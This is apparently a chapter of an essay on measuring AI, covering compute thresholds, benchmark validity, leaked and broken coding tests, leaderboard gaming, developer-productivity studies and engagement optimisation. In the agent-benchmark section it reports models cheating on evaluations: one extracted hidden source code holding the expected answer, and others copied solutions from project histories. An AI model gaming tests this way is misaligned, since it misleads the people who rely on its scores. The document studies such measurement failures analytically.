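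Removing all offensive text from training data may not be the best remedy. According to Mohri and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and others, 2025) argues that training a model on some toxic text gives it a clearer internal representation of toxicity, so developers can suppress toxicity more easily in later training. This argument concerns the model's behaviour and gives no reason to keep illegal images or people's private records.

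### Computation as a legal yardstick

Lawmakers have also adopted volume as a measure, usually the volume of computation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. A California law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

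DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters (*N*) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*D*), so the approximation 6*ND* gives about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for its text-prediction stage. That is 3 per cent below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act also counts later training and the production of synthetic data, so if reinforcement learning added 5 per cent, the model would cross the threshold, though crossing it would not in itself make the model more dangerous.

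Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, criticised rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size because developers have found better data and methods. A model can also do better by computing for longer when it answers a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. She suggested adjusting the threshold to the models released each year and combining it with direct measures of risk.

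The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test it for dangerous abilities. The estimate is also hard to dispute, and a threshold spares small developers the cost of evaluations. Heim and Koessler agreed that a threshold should not by itself determine what a developer has to do. Compute works best as a proxy when it is used as they proposed, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

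Training computation is a poor guide to which of two models is more capable. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less of it to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier and was weaker on most tests. Epoch thought OpenAI had got better results by applying more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, and expected GPT-6 to use more computation again. Both models probably exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the European presumption would cover them both, but a regulator who ranked them by computation would put the weaker model first.

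## Do benchmark scores measure the abilities they name?

Tests are a more direct guide to what a model can do than the number of operations used to train it. But a benchmark score shows only how a model did on one set of questions under one scoring rule, and people usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that the model reasons well or could do a programmer's job. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports that kind of conclusion. The idea comes from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who were writing about qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

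### School maths as an example

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, a baker makes 48 rolls, sells half in the morning and a third of the rest after lunch, and the model has to work out how many are left. A program marks the answer right if the final number matches the key. GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

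*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to illustrate construct validity, which it divides into several parts. A test has face validity if it looks right to a sensible reader, as GSM8K does. It has content validity if its questions cover every important part of the ability. GSM8K has no proofs, so it covers school arithmetic much better than mathematical reasoning. Ecological validity depends on how closely the test resembles real settings, and predictive validity depends on whether scores forecast later performance, such as getting a household budget right.

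A test has convergent validity if its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they are less closely related to scores on tests of something else. If GSM8K scores were more closely related to scores on a reading test than to scores on other maths tests, GSM8K might be a test of reading rather than maths. Its creators acknowledged that reading comprehension accounts for part of its difficulty.

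Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school maths problems, but they caution against extending the result to logical reasoning. They also think leaked questions have probably raised its scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, while many of the leading ones did about as well as on the originals.

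### Claims wider than the tests

Deborah Raji and colleagues made the best-known early case against "general" benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. They argued that researchers were treating ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as if they too covered everything. Because any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices about what to include, they thought that no dataset could measure general ability and that researchers should make narrower claims about what benchmarks measure.

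A defender could reply that opinion polls also question only a sample of people. This is fair if the people who build a benchmark define the range of tasks they care about and sample from it sensibly. Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark builders do this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

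About 78 per cent of the 445 papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight consisted entirely of readily available material, which can subtly bias a test. For example, maths competitions that ban calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score on their questions doesn't show how well a model handles harder numbers.

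Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The error formula that applies to ImageNet gives a typical error of 1.8 points for a model that scores 80 per cent on 500 questions, so a two-point lead may well be luck. Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53 per cent of the papers.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement after allowing for chance was only 0.52. A benchmark can also be valid if its creators never argued that it was. The review leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

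### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then dropped eight, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because results depended heavily on how models formatted their answers. For each remaining pair of benchmarks they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

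$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between model *i*'s places in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on tests of the same capability were mostly well correlated. However, reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as with one another, so the scores gave little reason to think the two labels referred to different abilities. Safety tests often correlated poorly even under the same label. Some pairs of tests for bias, or for whether a model refuses harmful requests, had correlations near or below zero.

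Agreement between benchmarks depended more on how they were scored than on their subject. In a regression that included both, sharing a scoring format had twice the effect of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks only into those marked by a language model and all the others, sharing a subject no longer predicted better agreement.

One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong: John, Maria, or "not answerable", which is correct. A model may pick John because it is biased, or because it reasons badly about what the sentence implies. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, so a company could improve its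 reported record on bias just by making its model better at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between safety tests as proof that the tests are bad, because "safety" may cover several separate things. A model can refuse to help with weapons but still reveal private data. Tests of refusal and of excessive refusal gave nearly opposite rankings, but their designers meant them to measure opposite faults.

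### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A score can also rise without any gain in ability when a model has already seen the answers, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault that programmers fixed in a public software project. The model gets a description of the fault and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it can't see.

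OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it advised developers to stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word, and Google's model needed only a problem's ID.

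OpenAI also audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The hidden tests often required details that the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name, so any correct fix that used another name failed.

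The 59.4 per cent is a share of the hard problems audited, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the other problems were sound, a good programmer who relied only on the descriptions might score about 84 per cent. The best published score was then 80.9 per cent, which left the benchmark little more to measure. The two faults also made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included a setting that was not in the problem description and came from the software's later release notes.

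OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. When OpenAI audited the test, an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and engineers judged 249 broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

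The best model's score of 80.3 per cent means it passed about 587 problems, but only 482 to 531 were sound by OpenAI's counts. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken problems, and at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Others had overly strict tests, which a model could pass by guessing or remembering what they required. Strict tests lower scores and lax ones raise them, but the errors need not cancel out, because a good memory helps a model on the strict tests and the lax ones let careless work pass.

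### The best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking run by the company LMArena, has no answer key to leak. A user types any request, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model with the same kind of formula that turns raters' choices into rewards. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time.

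Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could withhold the scores of versions they rejected. If the 27 versions were equally good and each score was typically 10 points off by chance, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which they could use for training.

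LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test several versions and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of less than 52 per cent, and said the gain would disappear as new users voted. LMArena nonetheless promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

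New votes remove luck, as LMArena says, but the versions may also differ in how much they please voters, and more votes only confirm that difference. LMArena considers this an advantage because it helps developers find their best model, but whether it does depends on how well a quick vote reflects the quality of an answer. In April 2025 a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, but the version Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers to typical requests, rather than how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences.

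Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from the site, which raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objected that this test has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the main complaint. He argued that if developers can discard bad scores in private, they have a reason to game the ranking, and the public learns less about how good their models usually are.

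### Eleven hours or 270

Benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using tools, give a model more ways to cheat. The research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It comes from fitting a curve like this one:

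$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

*t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a model completes most of the short tasks, the estimate of *h* depends heavily on the few longest tasks.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three times, treating the cheating differently each time.

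| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with software skill when it may only have been good at finding loopholes. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

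Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in 2026 that they could get near-perfect scores on several prominent agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites research in which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks in a test of airline bookings. Some requests in that test were impossible to fulfil, so leaving the bookings unchanged counted as the right result.

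Caban argues that the effects of faults in different parts of an agent test multiply. If the choice of tasks preserves 70 per cent of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80 per cent and the marking 75 per cent, at most 42 per cent survives. He presents this as a rule of thumb. The 42 per cent figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the marking stage for any of the benchmarks to which he applied the rule.

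### Two scores for one model

Scores can depend on the test set-up even when nobody cheats and the questions are sound. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions used with the number people needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the same model two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

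The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises a long history to fit the model's context window. With this harness Astra scored 96.7 per cent even on its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best score with the standard harness.

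Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for such features, reporting that they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without them, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again, and in long games it could no longer see its earliest moves.

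Each score is valid for a different purpose. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's features has good reason to look at the higher one. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, though it puts a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

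ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score does not measure the ability to handle most of what people deal with outside them.

### Why rankings can outlast scores

Many of these faults would matter less to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, if the faults affect both equally. Hardt's defence of benchmarks relies on this point, and the best evidence for it comes from ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed.

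The newest models' scores fell less than those of older models, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning against the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the longest to tune them. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. These results are strong evidence that the progress was real. However, the researchers had deliberately copied the way the first test was made, so a model that exploited some peculiarity of ImageNet photographs could have done well on both.

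Language models are harder to compare because developers choose different training text, and some of it resembles the tests. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, because a developer can include many questions like those on a test without including any of the actual ones. But when the researchers trained every model on the same practice material before testing, newer models' apparent advantage on two popular benchmarks largely disappeared.

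Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt extended the method in 2025 to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings based on the usual scores often conflicted from one benchmark to another. After each model had the same training for a benchmark, the rankings agreed well across all 24. These rankings show how good a model could become with further training, which helps a developer choose a model to build on but is less useful to someone who will use the model without training it.

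Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is also based on the tendency of scores to move together. It combines dozens of benchmarks by assuming that a model's score depends on a single ability:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C<sub>m</sub>* is the capability of model *m*, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula fits well enough to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. When Epoch analysed the scores without assuming a single ability, it found one dominant factor and a smaller second one. Models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at maths and vision scored highly on the second factor.

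The same pattern looks like a fault to Desai and colleagues, because tests with different names ought to be distinguishable. Both readings fit the numbers. Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, but each score is the sum of a general factor *g* and a specific skill *s*. If *s* has the same variance on both tests and is independent of *g*, the correlation between the scores is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(s)}$$

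With variances of 4 and 1, this comes to 0.8 even though the specific skills have nothing in common. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for such a factor. A common factor also doesn't have to be a single ability inside the models. Children's height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models have usually had more computing power, more data and better training together.

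Stable rankings are therefore good evidence that benchmarks detect real differences between models, but weak evidence about which ability a test measures. They can't show how well a model performs in absolute terms, because a fault that inflates every score by ten points leaves the order unchanged. They are also weaker evidence about models with similar abilities. Desai and colleagues' open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and general ability varies a great deal over such a range. It varies much less among a few leading models. If its variance fell from 4 to 0.25 in the example above, the correlation would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, and the two benchmarks would often rank different leading models first.

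## Do higher scores and greater output mean more useful work?

A software company can't tell from a model's first-place ranking how much of the model's code it could use. In most software projects, a programmer proposes a change in a pull request, and other programmers review it before merging it into the main version. Coding benchmarks usually replace that review with automatic tests.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

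For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and were not told which submissions were AI-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, so they were stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34 per cent into 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

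The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests, though OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found tests that rejected correct fixes.

*Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed METR's merge rates, found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, and concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. METR found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

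The newest model in METR's sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. A year later, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2. On a benchmark by Snorkel AI (2026) that reports a "tasteful solve rate", both models scored 34.7 per cent, as did Claude Fable 5. The two benchmarks use different problems, so the gap doesn't show how much of the models' code is badly written. The three models tied on Snorkel's benchmark by solving 33 problems each, but they had only 13 of those in common.

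Research has no equivalent of a test suite, which makes expert review more important. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may favour their own approach. But the study shows that an agent can complete every technical step without producing research that a specialist would accept.

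### Programmers misjudge their own speed

Like test scores, users' own impressions of AI tools can mislead, and METR's 2025 randomised trial is a strong argument against relying on those impressions alone. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. But according to METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

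So a job that would have taken 100 minutes without the tool took 119 with it, and the developer remembered it as 80. Skilled people judging work they had just done were wrong about whether the tool had helped. The slowdown might not apply to other kinds of work or later models, and METR (2025) considered it less robust than the finding that people are bad at estimating their speedup. Like Meehl's comparisons of experts and formulas, the trial shows that relying on expert judgement instead of measurement can lead to mistakes.

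METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time AI appeared to reduce the time tasks took by 18 per cent for the returning developers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

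Suppose a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer withholds three of those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 7 per cent. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some from taking part.

Even an accurate measure of speed wouldn't show whether the work was worth doing. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The gain in speed is huge, but without AI she might not have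 thought the dashboard worth building.

These are self-reports of the kind that the 2025 trial discredited, and only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

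### A company that doubled its pull requests

Employers often measure output instead. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

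The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this AI had caused, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how their coworkers' output changed in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI, at April's level of use, multiplied output by 1.46. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

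He and colleagues found little sign that developers were splitting one change into several small ones, as a target like this encourages them to do. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the target was announced, and rose only as each developer started using AI and then used it more. This is good evidence that people wrote more code, though He and colleagues stress that it doesn't show what the code was worth.

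The loss was in code review, which was not part of the target. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this sort of loss when a reward leaves out something that competes for the same resources, in this case programmers' time.

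The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The share that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Neither figure is a very sensitive measure of quality. If reviewers approve more code without reading it closely, a high merge rate is weaker evidence that the code is good. A fault may also stay hidden for months before anyone reverses the change that caused it. Better measures of quality would be service failures, faults reported by customers and the time needed to modify the new code a year later. The company could judge whether the extra features were worth building by looking at how many customers used them.

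### From writing code to shipping software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code becomes software that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same period could have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent, one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone.

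| Stage of work | Output as a multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 1.3 |

Someone who counted lines would report a seventeenfold gain, and someone who counted releases would report 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before it, and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. With the values that best fit their autocomplete data, a standard formula for this is

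$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

*Y* is the output of a stage, *X* is the output of the previous stage and *H* is the human effort available, all set to 1 before AI. If *X* rises to 10 and *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only to 1.59, and even an unlimited supply of code would hardly raise it further. With agents, output at several later stages, such as pull requests, rose more than the formula predicts, probably because agents help with more than writing code. The bottleneck may therefore ease as the tools improve.

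The 30 per cent rise in releases somewhat understates the gain. Agents that work alone can't publish a release directly, so the figure leaves them out, while the 180 per cent rise in commits includes them. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 145 per cent. Releases also vary in how much work they contain. A team that publishes on the first of every month could double the improvements in each version without publishing more often.

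Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, while downloads of new Chrome browser extensions continued to fall.

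The figures show that the number of new apps can double without any increase in how much people use them. Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that the extra apps did not benefit consumers by suiting their tastes better. If 50,000 apps a month became 100,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 per cent, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Useful apps can also take longer than three months to find an audience, and the data omits software that companies write for themselves.

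### Shares of code and counts of tokens

Companies often cite the share of their code that AI writes as a sign of progress. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed.

A share like this shows how widely people use the tools, but almost nothing about how much more they get done. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 20 and AI writes 80, AI's share is 80 per cent and her output hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 400, the share is again 80 per cent, but the output is five times as large. And if 100 lines would have done the same job as those 500, the extra code only adds maintenance work.

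Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. The accompanying *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports that this increased code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

The share of code attributed to AI also depends on what people count. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the coding agent Claude Code had signed or written just over 5 per cent of public commits on GitHub by early 2026, but many developers submit its work under their own names. To find out whether AI has made its programmers more productive, a company would learn more by comparing the time and money it takes to deliver a feature that customers use, with and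 without AI.

Token counts are an even weaker measure of useful work. Google said in May 2025 that its products and services were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. That rise shows that demand for computing has grown and that the company can supply it. But the count also goes up when a model reasons for longer before giving the same answer, when an agent fails and tries again, and when a product generates a summary that no user requested. It goes down when engineers get the same result with less computation.

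Tokens are a cost, and METR's review of ways to measure agents' ability treats them as one, alongside money and time. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. That may still be good value, since $856 is a small part of a programmer's monthly pay. But a manager who rewarded staff for using more tokens would be rewarding higher spending.

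One measure in METR's review, which comes from Mehmet Hamza Erol and colleagues, sets the cost against the result:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{probability of success}}$$

Suppose an agent spends $3 on each attempt to fix a fault, and 60 per cent of its attempts pass the tests. Each passing fix then costs $5. If maintainers would merge only half of those, each usable fix costs $10. METR adds that the cost should ideally include everything the work requires. If a programmer also spends $15 worth of time reviewing each passing fix, the cost rises to $20 per passing fix and $40 per usable one. Human review accounts for $30 of that $40, and a token count leaves it out.

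## Does optimising for engagement and approval serve users?

A programmer can usually tell whether an AI agent fixed a bug. A company that runs a video site or a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people usually doesn't know what each person wanted, so it can't work out a cost per success. It can see what they click, how long they stay and whether they come back. Companies call these measures engagement, and many train their systems to increase it.

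### Why companies trust what people do

The argument for optimising for engagement is that people's choices are better evidence of what they value than their stated opinions. Choosing to spend an evening watching a film is stronger evidence than praising it in a survey, which takes little effort. Someone may say in a survey that she wants more documentaries and then watch comedies every night, and a service that followed her survey answers would bore her. Few users answer surveys anyway, whereas everyone leaves a record of use. People also misjudge their own experience, as when developers in METR's trial wrongly thought AI had saved them time. If people keep returning to a product when they could easily go elsewhere, they probably get something from it.

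YouTube adopted watch time because recommending videos based on clicks had rewarded misleading preview pictures, even if viewers left within seconds. In an August 2012 blog post that treated longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers, YouTube explained that its recommendations now favoured videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on later videos in the same session. Two months later, it applied the same principle to search.

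Some video makers had already tried to exploit the recommendations by shortening their videos so that more people would finish them, or lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would reliably work, because it counted the whole viewing session. It also gave commercial reasons for the change. Households still spent several hours a day watching television, and more viewing on YouTube could bring in more revenue.

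YouTube took the rise in viewing time as evidence of success, but viewing time would go up whether people were enjoying themselves more or finding it harder to stop.

### When more use means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a platform that only wants to help its users can mistake engagement for enjoyment. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host assumes the guest enjoyed them and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

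In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item in a feed grips the impulsive side with probability *p*, and the user then goes on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise the reflective side decides. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. For a user who visits the platform, the expected number of items *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are

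$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items she views after she has had enough. She gains nothing from these and loses *W* on each.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform finds content that is harder to stop watching but no better.

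| Chance that an item grips the user (*p*) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

When *p* reaches five-sixths, the user's use of the platform has doubled and her net benefit has fallen to zero. Beyond that point visiting would leave her worse off, so she quits, and engagement that had been rising steadily stops abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content changes only in this way, the version with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

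Better content could also have produced a session of ten items. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the user views ten items and gains 10. The platform can't tell from the length of the session which of these changes it has made. Real changes may combine the two. If *v* rises by 0.8*p*, so that more gripping items are also somewhat better, the user's benefit rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls.

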